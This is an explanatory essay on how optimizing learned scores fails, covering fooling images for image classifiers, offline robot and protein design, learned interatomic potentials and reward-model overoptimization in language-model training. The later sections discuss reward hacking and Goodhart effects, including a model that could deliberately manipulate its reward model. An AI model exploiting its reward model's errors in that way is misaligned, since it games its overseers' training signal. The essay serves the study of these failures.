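A classifier computes a score f_y(x) for each class y, and the probability it gives a class is the exponential of that class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a common way to interpret such a network as an energy model, in which −f_y(x) is the energy of image x with label y. Adding the same function c(x) to every score doesn't affect the class probabilities, but it lowers the energy of each image by c(x). So training for classification alone does not determine how the energy varies from image to image, even among the training data. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy.

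In an adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier choose the wrong class. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the explanation that these examples arise because networks behave roughly linearly. As in the calculation above, thousands of tiny changes that all push a score the same way add up to a large change in the score.

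Fooling images can also be made without starting from a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary search that altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. Within 50 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned 99.99% confidence to images unrecognizable as digits. For AlexNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, evolved patterns reached a median confidence of 88.1%. Searching over individual pixels reached only 21.6% after four times as many generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

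Nguyen and colleagues attribute these images to the way a classifier divides the space. The region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part occupied by real images of that class, and the classifier can assign high confidence to a point deep inside this region even when no training image is nearby. They suggest that a model of the images themselves would be harder to fool, because it could assign such an image a low probability. The false-positive rates for clothing energies show that this protection can fail.

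Many of the errors that produce fooling images are systematic. For example, an image evolved as a baseball had red stitching on white, and removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the confidence a little. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found that people can predict to some extent how a network will label such images, although they probably don't truly recognize the objects. Networks also share some errors. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second AlexNet from a different random start, it gave the same label to 64% of the first one's fooling images, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6%. Searching against the average of three different networks still produced images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

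Newer classifiers are no harder to fool. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (*SPOOF*, 2025) started from a black image and repeatedly set one colour value of one pixel at random, keeping each change that raised the classifier's confidence. With 50,000 attempts per class, they reached median confidences of 96.9% on AlexNet, 98.0% on the later ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, while changing less than 4% of the image.

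An obvious remedy is to collect fooling images and train the classifier to put them in a class of their own, much as negative samples raise the energy of bad outputs. Gupta and colleagues tried this for three search methods, with these median confidences before and after retraining:

| Search method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
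| Evolved pixels | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
| One pixel at a time | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

The one-pixel search had three times as many attempts after retraining, so its figures don't show that retraining made matters worse. Only one of the nine combinations improved greatly. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues found a large improvement for evolved patterns on AlexNet, from 88.1% to 11.7%, but none on digits even after 15 rounds. Their retrained AlexNet also classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same pattern generator as fooling images. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which would not protect it from other kinds of search.

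### Does robust training change such images?

Adversarial training repeatedly alters a network's training images to fool it and teaches it to classify the altered versions correctly. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) reports that alterations against an ordinary classifier look like noise on the original picture, while those against an adversarially trained one gradually come to resemble the target class. Training the network to be smooth was enough to produce this effect. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that standard attacks made about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid. In some of these, people saw features of a bird, deer or dog that were not in the original, so the search had changed the content of the image and not just exploited an error.

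The improvement doesn't extend far from the data. Borji reversed the usual attack by changing an image greatly while keeping the classifier confident in the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100%, with confidence near 1, while a second network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. A five-person pilot also found that the images had become hard to recognize. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

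The distances probably explain why. A common limit in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the brightness range per value, which allows a total distance of at most 1.7. Borji's images were up to 16 units away. Robust training can make the energy reliable close to each training image but leave it unchanged elsewhere.

An energy score computed from the same classifier detected none of these images. A detector that measured distance from the training data in the network's internal features caught all of them until Borji included it in the attack. A fixed detector is another learned score, and an attacker who can optimize against it can exploit its errors too.

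### Mixture states in Hopfield networks

In the older literature on associative memory, spurious states have a different origin. A Hopfield network has D units, each +1 or −1, and stores K patterns with the energy

E = −½[(overlap with pattern 1)² + … + (overlap with pattern K)²]

where the overlap is the number of units that agree with a pattern minus the number that disagree. At a stored pattern, one overlap is D and the others are small, so the energy is about −D²/2. Now set each unit by majority vote among three stored patterns. For random patterns, the result agrees with each of them on three quarters of the units, so all three overlaps are D/2 and the energy is about −3D²/8. The three patterns together push every unit toward its majority value, so this mixture is also a minimum.

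Interference also damages the stored patterns. In the analysis by Krotov and colleagues, where a network of D units stores K patterns, a pattern holds each unit in place with a strength of about D, while the other patterns add random pushes with a standard deviation of about √(KD). In a network of 1,000 units, these pushes almost never flip a unit when 50 patterns are stored, but they flip about 8% of the units at the first update when 500 are stored.

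A better search helps to avoid mixture states, because they have higher energy than the stored patterns. But it also finds more fooling images and more of the oversaturated pictures that long sampling runs produce, because these score better than real data. Mixtures can also be useful. In diffusion models, Krotov and colleagues describe spurious states as a stage between memorizing the training images and generalizing from them.

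### Which remedies remove which cause?

More training data, longer sampling runs during training and added noise at sampling time each work on some causes but not on others:

| Cause | More data | Longer training runs | Noise when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training runs | No | Yes, if the chains come close to equilibrium | No |
| Peak of a correct density | No | No | Yes |
| Unvisited regions | Only near the new data | Partly | No |
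| Selection of errors | Partly, if errors shrink | Partly, if the runs find the errors | Partly, by weakening the search |

Noise can also be used to test whether a suspicious minimum is only the untypical peak of a good density. If it is, a chain started there and run at temperature 1 will regain the missing variation and produce normal samples. The flower experiment by Nijkamp and colleagues effectively included this test, and its oversaturated images show that an untypical peak can't be the whole explanation there. The transformer energy TEM ran at a far lower temperature, so part of its loss of variety may be the harmless effect of settling at such a peak.

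The evidence on whether more training data makes networks harder to fool is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found it harder to fool AlexNet into classifying an image as a cat or dog, and ImageNet has many more training images of cats and dogs than of other kinds of object. But ImageNet also divides cats and dogs into many similar breeds, and an image that scores well for one breed tends to score well for others, which lowers the network's confidence in each. More than a decade later, ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks to fool with single pixels.

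Noise can make the problem worse in a region that training never visited, because it favours large volumes. If such a region is twice as wide as the data's region in each of 3,072 directions, its volume is 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹, times as large. Unless its energy is at least 2,129 units higher, it holds more probability than the data's region, and a sampler that runs long enough will spend most of its time there.

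## What happens when a learned score is optimized to design proteins, molecules or materials?

Engineers often use a learned score to search for the best new protein, robot or crystal, then build the top-scoring design or simulate it accurately. The result shows whether the score was right, which is much harder to establish for a generated photograph. In most of these cases, the network learned its score from measured or computed examples, without any sampling or descent during training. Optimizing beyond the training regime therefore means leaving the range of the training data, rather than exceeding a number of sampling steps.

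### Climbing a model of past designs

In offline design, a developer has a fixed list of past designs with measured scores, and cannot test new designs until the search is over. The simplest method is to fit a network f(x) to the scores, start from a good past design and climb:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f(xₜ)

A higher score is better here, so the energy is −f and the climb is ordinary descent on it.

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects eight problems for comparing such methods. One is to choose 60 numbers that set the size, orientation and position of the limbs of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, so that it runs as fast as possible. The researchers hid the best 40% of their collected robots to leave room for improvement over the training data. A simulator computed the true score of any new robot.

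Plain ascent made these robots worse. It took 200 steps from each of the 128 best training designs. The best starting design scored 0.565 on a normalized scale, but the best design after ascent scored only 0.293. When the score was the lowest prediction of five separately trained networks, the best final design reached 0.479, still below the best starting design.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), tracked the true score at each step of optimization on two tasks. With plain gradient ascent, the true score rose to a peak and soon fell, much like the overoptimization curves for language models. The paper plotted only the true score, but gradient ascent with small enough steps always raises the predicted score, so the two must move in opposite directions after the peak.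 A developer who cannot test designs along the way cannot tell where the peak is.

Staying very close to the training data would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most improvements. *Design-Bench* explains how a search can succeed outside that data. Suppose the score is a sum of contributions from separate parts of a design, and the data include the best version of each part, but never all in the same design. A model that has learned the contributions can combine the best parts into a design better than any in the data.

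### Lowering the score where the climb ends

Conservative objective models (COMs), the method that Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, correct the score at the points that ascent finds. During training, they repeatedly run 50 steps of ascent on the current f from training designs, and then minimize

½ × (average of (f(x) − y)² over the data) + α × [(average of f over the endpoints) − (average of f over the data)]

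where y is the measured score. The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers f at the endpoints and raises it on the data, so that the model isn't pessimistic everywhere.

The effect is easy to calculate if the network can set f(x) separately for each design. Let d be the frequency of a design in the data and m its frequency among the endpoints. Holding the endpoints fixed and setting the derivative to zero gives

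f(x) = y + α(1 − m/d)

The prediction f drops below the measured score where the density of climb endpoints, m, exceeds the density of data, d, and rises above it where m is less than d. If the climbs don't move the designs, m equals d and the correction is zero. Where there are no data, d is zero and the loss keeps falling as f falls, so only the network's tendency to vary smoothly limits the drop.

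Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically during training. They scale the measured scores to a standard deviation of 1 and require the average prediction at the endpoints to exceed the average on the data by no more than τ. For designs with continuous values, τ is 0.5, so 50 steps of ascent should raise the prediction by at most half a standard deviation on average.

This is almost the same as training with negative samples. With E = −f, the bracket becomes the average energy of the data minus the average energy of the endpoints, and the maximum-likelihood rule follows the gradient of that difference. Beckham and Pal (2023) point out in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* that the method is contrastive divergence without the noise, because the climbs start at the data. The same network then has to predict a design's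 score and represent how typical the design is.

Beckham and Pal found that these two jobs conflict. In their test problem, the data lie on a spiral and the score is highest at its centre, where there are no data. They struggled to find an α that produced samples both on the spiral and near the centre. Training a separate network for each job and adding the two outputs worked better, because they could then change the weight on the score without altering the model of the data.

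COMs also have a training regime of the older kind, because the negative samples come from 50 steps of ascent from the data. Trabucco and colleagues also run the final search for 50 steps, to keep it where training has corrected the score. They prove that if α is large enough and the true score and the network meet smoothness assumptions, the average prediction at the endpoints does not exceed the average true score. The guarantee doesn't cover individual designs or much longer climbs. In their experiments, the true score stayed high over a range of climb lengths. A larger τ made it more stable within the range they tested, even though a larger τ permits more overestimation.

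### Which benchmark scores can be trusted?

The table compares plain ascent with COMs on five tasks. The best-of-128 scores come from *Design-Bench* and the medians from the 2021 paper.

| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | COMs, best of 128 | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant limbs | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.944 | 0.519 |
| Limbs of a second robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
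| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 2.056 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor formula | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.973 | 0.497 |

The three robot tasks are the best evidence because a simulator computes the true score. COMs greatly improved both the best design and the median on Ant, and the best design on each of the three tasks beat the training data. But most designs for the hopping robot were still much worse than the best training design, so the method depended on testing many candidates and keeping the best.

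Plain ascent did better on superconductors, but nobody made the materials. Their "true" scores came from a random forest, another learned model, which ranked held-out measured materials well (a rank correlation of about 0.92). Nobody knows how accurate it is for formulas that ascent has pushed beyond the measured ones. The benchmark's task on drug-like molecules also uses a random forest, with a lower rank correlation of 0.71. On that task, plain ascent scored 0.307 and COMs 0.633, while the best training molecule scored 0.605.

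The training data for the DNA task are the lower-scoring half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so every sequence outside the data scores at least as high as every sequence in them. Any search that leaves the data will therefore seem to succeed, which makes the task useless for detecting worthless designs.

Newer methods often use a generative model instead of climbing the learned score directly. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) cites several that guide diffusion models toward designs with high scores.

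### Proteins that only a predictor could fold

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and estimates the prediction's reliability. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, 2022) used it to design symmetric complexes, in which several copies of one protein fit together. They started from random sequences and made random changes, favouring those that raised AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted complex. Successful searches usually settled within a few hundred steps.

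Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with high confidence and had bacteria produce them. Virtually none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median soluble yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the expected size and type of structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, like the fooling images that score well with a classifier.

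To test this, the researchers kept the backbones (the path of each chain through space) and replaced the sequences. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposed 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and they used AlphaFold2 only to check them. Of the 96 redesigned proteins tested, 71 were produced in large amounts, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre. Fifty were about the right size, and a more exact measurement showed that at least 21 had the right number of copies of the chain. The researchers determined crystal structures for seven designs, which typically differed from the predictions by 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond.

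So the search had found good backbones but bad sequences. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, which introduced the second network, likewise describes the experiment as an attempt to rescue failed designs. The redesigned proteins had to pass slightly stricter confidence filters, which are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The redesign also selected much less strongly for AlphaFold2's errors. By the bound in the previous section, choosing the best of 48 independent candidates adds at most 2.8 standard deviations of error on average. A search of several hundred steps can add far more, because each step builds on the changes already kept.

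Part of the failure may come from the score lacking information about solubility. AlphaFold2 learned from proteins whose structures researchers had determined, which usually requires making the protein in quantity, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to drop for a sequence that would clump together inside a bacterium. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. RoseTTAFold2, another structure predictor, confidently predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned sequences but only a minority of the original ones, so it could have identified most of the bad sequences before anyone made them.

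### What BindCraft changes

BindCraft, a 2025 pipeline for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, still optimizes a sequence against AlphaFold2, and does so with gradients, which usually exploit errors faster than random changes do. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its safeguards. The search uses all five versions of AlphaFold's model for complexes, to avoid exploiting the peculiarities of one. A relative of ProteinMPNN then replaces the sequence everywhere except where the protein touches its target. Finally, the design must pass checks by AlphaFold's model for single proteins and by PyRosetta, software that scores structures with hand-built energy terms.

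According to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report that 10% to 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. This is much better than optimizing against AlphaFold2 alone, though binding a target is a different task from assembling into a symmetric complex. The figures describe the whole pipeline, so they don't show which safeguard contributes most.

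A design can pass several computational checks and still not work. BindCraft's developers built it to design small proteins, and an independent study, *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, tested it on short peptides. The study reports strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but no detectable binding for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that cancer drugs often target.

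### Low force error and unstable simulations

An interatomic potential takes the positions of atoms and returns their physical energy. Its minima should be stable structures, and its slope gives the forces on the atoms. Learned potentials imitate density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate for many materials but slow.

Developers usually test a potential by comparing its forces with DFT forces on held-out structures. *Forces are not Enough* (2022) tested learned potentials in molecular simulations instead and found that low force error did not ensure a stable simulation. To see how this can happen, suppose the forces are badly wrong for one structure in 100,000. A test set of 1,000 structures then has a 99% chance of containing no such structure, while a simulation of a million steps would reach about ten if it visited structures at the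 same rate. After the first one, the wrong forces may push the atoms into structures even less like the training data.

*MLIP Arena* (2025) also criticizes reliance on errors relative to DFT and tests potentials on chemical reactions and under extreme conditions. Searching for the most stable crystal is an even harder test, because the search looks for the lowest energies anywhere. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025) ran such searches on materials made of a single element. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) counts that study among the evidence that current potentials are good enough for single-element searches, and extends the test to compounds.

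### Twelve potentials with the same false minimum

Marcial and colleagues used twelve general-purpose potentials, as released, to search for the most stable structures of twelve compounds. Each search began with 100 random arrangements of atoms. Over 100 generations, it altered and combined arrangements, added some new random ones, and moved each one to a nearby energy minimum, for a total of 10,000 minimizations.

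With nearly all the potentials, the searches found the right structure for most compounds, but silver perchlorate was the exception. Its real crystal has four oxygen atoms around each chlorine atom, whereas all twelve potentials had many deep minima in which oxygen atoms had paired into O₂ molecules. The table gives the energy, relative to the real crystal, of the lowest-energy structure found, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The ranking error is the typical error in comparing low-energy structures of the other compounds.

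| Potential | Training structures | Ranking error | Lowest structure found for silver perchlorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET-MAD | 0.1 million | 15.9 | −157 |
| MatterSim | 17 million | 21.7 | −179 |
| MACE-mh-1 | 110 million | 9.2 | −206 |
| PET-OAM | 113 million | 4.3 | −160 |
| EquiformerV3 | 113 million | 3.4 | −180 |

EquiformerV3 was the most accurate of the twelve models on ordinary low-energy structures, but its false minimum was more than 50 times as deep as its typical error. PET-OAM was trained on about a thousand times as many structures as PET-MAD, but its false minimum was no shallower. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the training data contain too little molecular oxygen in solids. They expect that retraining with such structures would easily solve the problem, but did not try it.

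Newer training data do seem to have fixed other errors. MACE-MATPES, an older relative of MACE-mh-1, gave a silver perchlorate structure an energy about 10 electronvolts per atom below that of the real crystal, which is more than it takes to break most solids into separate atoms. It also gave wrong structures of titanium dioxide and two other compounds lower energies than the right ones. MACE-mh-1 didn't make these three errors, though it made a small new one on another compound. The developers changed the network as well as the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

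The number of training structures is not decisive either. M3GNet, the oldest of the twelve potentials, was trained on 0.2 million structures, twice as many as PET-MAD. But M3GNet gave a wrong structure a lower energy than the right one for ten of the eleven compounds with a clear comparison, while PET-MAD did so for only two. PET-MAD may have done better because its developers chose their training data for variety, although the two networks also differ in design.

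The searches even found a false minimum in the reference calculation. For Na₂CN₂, they found a loosely packed structure that is slightly more stable than the known crystal according to the standard version of DFT, but clearly less stable according to every other version that Marcial and colleagues tried. For MgB₃C₃, they found a structure that is more stable than any previously proposed according to all the versions. The standard version gave both structures a lower energy than the previous best, so distinguishing the discovery from the error required calculations with other versions.

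### What exposed each error

The three kinds of search differ in what they changed and how far they went, but in each case the evidence of failure came from something other than the score being optimized.

| | Robots | Proteins | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changed | Limbs or controller weights | Amino acids | Positions of atoms and shape of the repeating unit |
| Where it started | Best training designs | Random sequences | Random arrangements |
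| How far it went | 200 gradient steps per design | A few hundred random changes per design | 10,000 minimizations per search |
| What exposed the error | A simulator | Production in bacteria, and a second predictor | Comparison with the known crystal |
| What helped | Lowering the score where climbs end | New sequences from a second network | Probably broader data, but not for silver perchlorate |

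Distance from the training data did not by itself predict failure. The protein complexes that Wicky and colleagues confirmed differ considerably from all previously known structures. In the crystal study, most potentials did well on two compounds whose structure types were proposed recently. Marcial and colleagues explain that the arrangement of neighbors around each atom was still familiar, whereas an O₂ molecule inside a solid was not. This resembles the explanation in *Design-Bench*, where a search succeeds by combining familiar parts.

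However, designs made of familiar parts can still fail. The protein sequences that failed in bacteria used the same twenty amino acids and the same kinds of backbone as those that worked. They failed because of how these parts were combined. AlphaFold2 had scored the failed combinations highly, but RoseTTAFold2 mostly had not.

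## Is reward-model overoptimization the same failure?

A reward model learns from labelled examples, as do the scores that engineers use to design proteins and robots. People compare pairs of a chatbot's responses to the same prompt, and a network learns to score the preferred response higher. Developers then optimize for high scores, and past some point the responses get worse. This looks much like what happens when a short-run energy is sampled for too long, and the two failures share some causes. But a reward model is wrong mainly where it had few examples, whereas short-run training can misplace a minimum however many examples there are.

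### The reference policy is part of the energy

In this field, a policy π is a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses y. Developers usually start from a reference policy π₀ and maximize the average reward r minus a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from it:

(average of r(y) under π) − β D(π‖π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses from π. To find the best policy, define

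π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its energy, up to a constant, is

E(y) = −log π₀(y) − r(y)/β

A reward model is therefore a negative energy, and the reference policy supplies the rest of the energy function. Dai and Du call an energy-based model that corrects a base distribution in this way a residual energy-based model. The weight β acts as a temperature on the reward. When β is large, the policy stays close to π₀, and as β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that π₀ can produce.

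Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that curve by exp(r/β) moves its centre up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so

gain in average reward = σ√(2D)

The policy's divergence D must quadruple for the gain to double. Researchers therefore often plot results against d = √D, which makes the score they optimize rise in roughly a straight line.

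### Best-of-n selection as a search

The simplest way to optimize a reward is best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is a random search with no gradient. Its divergence from the reference policy depends only on n, provided there are no ties. If u is a response's percentile in reward, written as a number between 0 and 1, then u is uniform for a single draw and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

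D = log n − (n − 1)/n

Faria and Smith (2025) show in *Sample, Don't Search* that best-of-n roughly matches π* with a β that shrinks as n grows. This requires strong assumptions, including that rewards follow a mixture of bell curves. For a single bell curve, their formula gives β = 0.62σ for 16 responses and 0.32σ for 1,024. Drawing more responses therefore lowers the temperature β, which by itself moves the procedure from sampling toward pure maximization.

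*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) separates the two effects. It picks one of the n responses at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward at a fixed temperature. Increasing n then brings the output distribution closer to π* at that temperature. Ordinary best-of-n is the special case where the temperature is zero.

### Measuring overoptimization with an artificial judge

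Measuring how true quality changes during optimization would take more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized policies against each proxy while recording the gold score as a stand-in for true quality.

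The gold score first rose and then fell. Its gain over the initial policy followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights to raise the reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In these curves, α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is not the penalty weight. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses and then checked it with up to 60,000, so the check tested the formula's predictions beyond the range used to choose it. They warn that the other formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

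An invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shows the shape of the best-of-n curve:

| d | KL divergence | Responses n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. Beyond the peak, best-of-n lowers the score slowly, since losing a quarter of the gain takes about 150 times as many responses as reaching the peak. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d = e³, or about 20. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how hard two methods optimize. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the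 proxy score.

Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The curve is therefore close to a plot of quality against run length, like those for the Boltzmann machines, but its peak depended on the reward model instead of the length of the training runs. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More comparisons also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

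Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward network. Since r equals β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, a policy can represent its own reward, so direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of such policies. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length during training did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

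### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens to a proxy. Most of them have counterparts among learned energies:

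| Kind | What goes wrong | Counterpart among learned energies |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting a high proxy score also selects its random error | Taking the best of many candidates whose scores have independent errors |
| Extremal | The search reaches states where the proxy no longer tracks the goal | False minima with paired oxygen atoms in silver perchlorate |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal | Images with a baseball's red stitching but no baseball |
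| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy | People who design images to deceive a classifier |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players, but as in the earlier calculation with bell-curve errors, a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore reason that such random error cannot explain why the gold score falls. They attribute the fall, and with it the coefficient β, mainly to the extremal kind, and they take the smaller β of larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness. This interpretation is plausible, but their experiments did not test it separately.

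Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal kind into two. In the first, a model is too simple, or was fitted to too few observations, to capture a relationship outside the range of its data. The oxygen structures missing from the crystal data are an example. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. AlphaFold2's confidence may be an example of the second kind, since high confidence usually went together with solubility among the proteins in its training data, but often did not among sequences generated by a search.

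The causal kind requires an intervention, such as a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the policy would write anyway. Gao and colleagues do describe a related case. Informative responses tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for length produces longer responses that are no better. They expect this would look much like the regressional kind in their data. They did not expect the adversarial kind, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

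The symptoms of a short-run energy resemble those of extremal Goodhart. In the bowl example, lowering the energy moves a point closer to the data until it reaches their average of 10, then farther away until it reaches the minimum at 15.35. But extremal Goodhart is usually explained by moving outside the region where a relationship was learned, whereas in the bowl the relationship reverses exactly where the data are.

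### When a KL penalty does not help

The harm from random error depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an independent error. If the error is normally distributed, optimizing the measure does little harm. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are more common than large values of the goal, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

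Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty does not prevent this failure. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. Now change the policy so that it exceeds t with probability 10/t. Responses above t have an average reward of 2t, so they contribute 20 to the average, whatever t is. The divergence is approximately

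(10/t) log(10t) − 10/t

When t rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the policy's rate of extreme responses falls from one in 100 to one in 100,000 and its divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.00015, but the average reward stays at about 22. Nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before, so if the extreme rewards are errors, the quality of its responses has not improved. If rewards follow a bell curve, extreme rewards are so rare that making them common enough to maintain the average requires more and more divergence as t grows.

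The normalizing constant Z in the formula for π* is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no best policy, much as the Gaussian short-run model had no valid energy when its training run was too short.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If error and true quality are independent, both are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They found the same contrast when they selected all responses above a threshold instead of using a KL penalty. The independence assumption is doubtful, as they acknowledge, since a reward model may well err most on particular kinds of bad response.

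Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chatbot, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. The reference policy's share of the energy therefore protects against strange outputs here. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by five standard deviations.

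Limiting the reward of each response also prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Neither protection stops ordinary overoptimization. In reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

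### Sampling in place of maximizing

Work from 2025 looks for ways to use an imperfect reward without pushing it to its maximum. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, draws samples from π* at a fixed β. It starts with a response from the language model, picks a random position and lets the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp[(new reward − old reward)/β] × old length/new length)

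The ratio of lengths corrects for the choice of position. Repeating these steps gives a chain whose equilibrium distribution is π*. The method then picks the most common final answer in the chain, or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others.

Faria and Smith tested it on school mathematics problems with a reward model trained for that task. The error rate of best-of-n first fell and then rose as they spent more computation, while QAlign's continued to fall. They also tested a general reward model on five sets of tasks, with 1,024 responses per question from the same language model:

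| Method | Uses the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | No | 62.3% |
| Majority vote weighted by reward | Yes | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Yes | 67.1% |

Much of the gap between QAlign and best-of-n comes from voting, since a plain majority vote without any reward model already beats best-of-n by 8.8 points. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison. It targets the same distribution π* as QAlign but draws all its responses independently from the original model. Good responses may be rare among these, whereas QAlign's chain can move toward them.

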